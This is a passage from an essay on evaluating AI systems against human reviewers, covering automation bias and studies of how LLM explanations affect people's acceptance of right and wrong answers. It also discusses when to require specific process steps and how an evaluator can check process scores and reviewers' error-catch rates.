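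This tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes the bias worse, but found no direct test of this among the studies reviewed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce the bias and that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

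Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They randomly assigned 25 people who had finished high school to each kind, and showed each person eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

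| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the model's reasoning and the one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative". Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. The description fits the one-sided arguments better, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the differences in the last column could all be due to chance.

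More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong, so their suspicion was justified. This supports the idea that B's patchy explanations could help reviewers, though the researchers did not randomly vary how clear the reasoning was.

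*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment that varied whether an answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people noticed flaws in a model's reasoning. People who agreed with the model and trusted it more noticed fewer flaws. That correlation doesn't show that trust caused them to miss flaws, because a person who misses a flaw also has less reason to distrust the model.

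*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with specialists. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI.

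When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed its diagnosis about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw little or no explanation, so the reasoning did not seem to make them more gullible. But when they saw a differential diagnosis listing five possibilities, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The differential diagnosis was the most misleading way to present a wrong answer in this experiment, and it is the format that Rao and colleagues' test requires.

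Spitzer and colleagues' data give only limited support to their view that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could check it. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% if the reasoning was wrong. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with only four wrong diagnoses in the 20 cases. In cases where its output was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

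In the study *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

The evidence that well-written explanations hide errors is mixed, and the 20-point gap in the clinic example may be too large. The biggest gap between types of explanation in the study by Palod and colleagues was 11 points. If reviewers caught 42% of A's errors and 53% of B's, as the figures for one-sided and two-sided arguments would suggest, about 104 of A's failures and 47 of B's would remain. A would still be a much worse choice, mainly because it fails more often to begin with.

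### When to require the process anyway

Sometimes the clinic would be right to insist on a step even if it doesn't improve average results. The simplest reason is that the law requires it, as when a hospital must obtain consent or a lender must give reasons for refusing a loan. Good results don't excuse a breach of that duty. A high process score doesn't rule out a breach, because a system that scores 95 could have left out the required step in all of the other 5% of cases. The hospital or lender should check that step separately in every case.

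People may also need a record of the process to contest a decision. Suppose the 1,000 cases are claims for a benefit, nobody reviews them, and every failure is a wrongful refusal. A records the facts and the rule it used, so 70% of the people it wrongly refuses appeal and win. B gives no usable reasons, so nobody wins an appeal against it. Appeals then cut A's failures from 180 to 54, while B's stay at 100, so A becomes the better system.

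This works only if the recorded reasons are the ones A used to decide the claim. If A refused someone because of her address but wrote that her income was too high, she would waste her appeal proving her income. An evaluator can test for this mismatch by changing one fact at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality.

Rare disasters are another reason, because good average results, such as Waymo's crash record, can't rule them out. A hospital would be right to require a system to check every dose against a safe maximum, even if a test of 1,000 cases showed no benefit. The case for such a step is strongest when someone can explain how it would prevent the disaster.

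Past results are also a weaker guide to unfamiliar conditions, such as a new disease, where memorised patterns may fail. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a test of this by Suhana Bedi and colleagues. They replaced the right option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was the only correct choice in 68 of them. The researchers concluded that the models they tested were not ready for clinical work.

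Bedi and colleagues tested the models' reasoning by changing the questions and scoring the answers, without grading any written explanations. Evaluators who worry about how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions can often do the same.

### Checks before delegating

An evaluator can find out whether a process score is worth using by comparing it with results case by case. B's 100 failures could be spread across its cases in very different ways:

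| | Failures among 600 cases with every step taken | Failures among 400 cases with a step skipped |
|---|---|---|
| The steps make no difference | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| The steps may matter | 20 (3%) | 80 (20%) |

B has the same process score and the same number of failures in both rows. In the second row, the steps might prevent failures, or B might skip them mostly on hard cases. The evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the cases and requiring the steps in a randomly chosen half.

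She should also read the cases in which the two scores disagree. In the second row, these are the 20 failures in which B took every step and the 320 successes in which it skipped one. The failures may reveal a step that the scoring key should include but doesn't. The successes may reveal a good method that the key doesn't include, a step that B took but the log omits, or luck.

Evaluators should judge an unlisted method before learning its result, to avoid outcome bias. If the method is sound, they should add it to the key and rescore every system and person, not just the one that used it.

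People should do the same cases as the AI system under the same rules, and graders shouldn't know whose work they are reading. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians in this way. Panels of physicians rated answers to 507 written cases. Such a comparison can test step 3 of the argument against delegation, but only for the quality of written answers.

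If people will review the system's work, the evaluator should measure what share of the errors they catch instead of assuming it. She can plant known errors among ordinary cases, show reviewers the same explanations they will see in practice, and count how many of the errors they find. About 100 planted errors per system would usually distinguish a catch rate of 30% from one of 50%. She should also count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.
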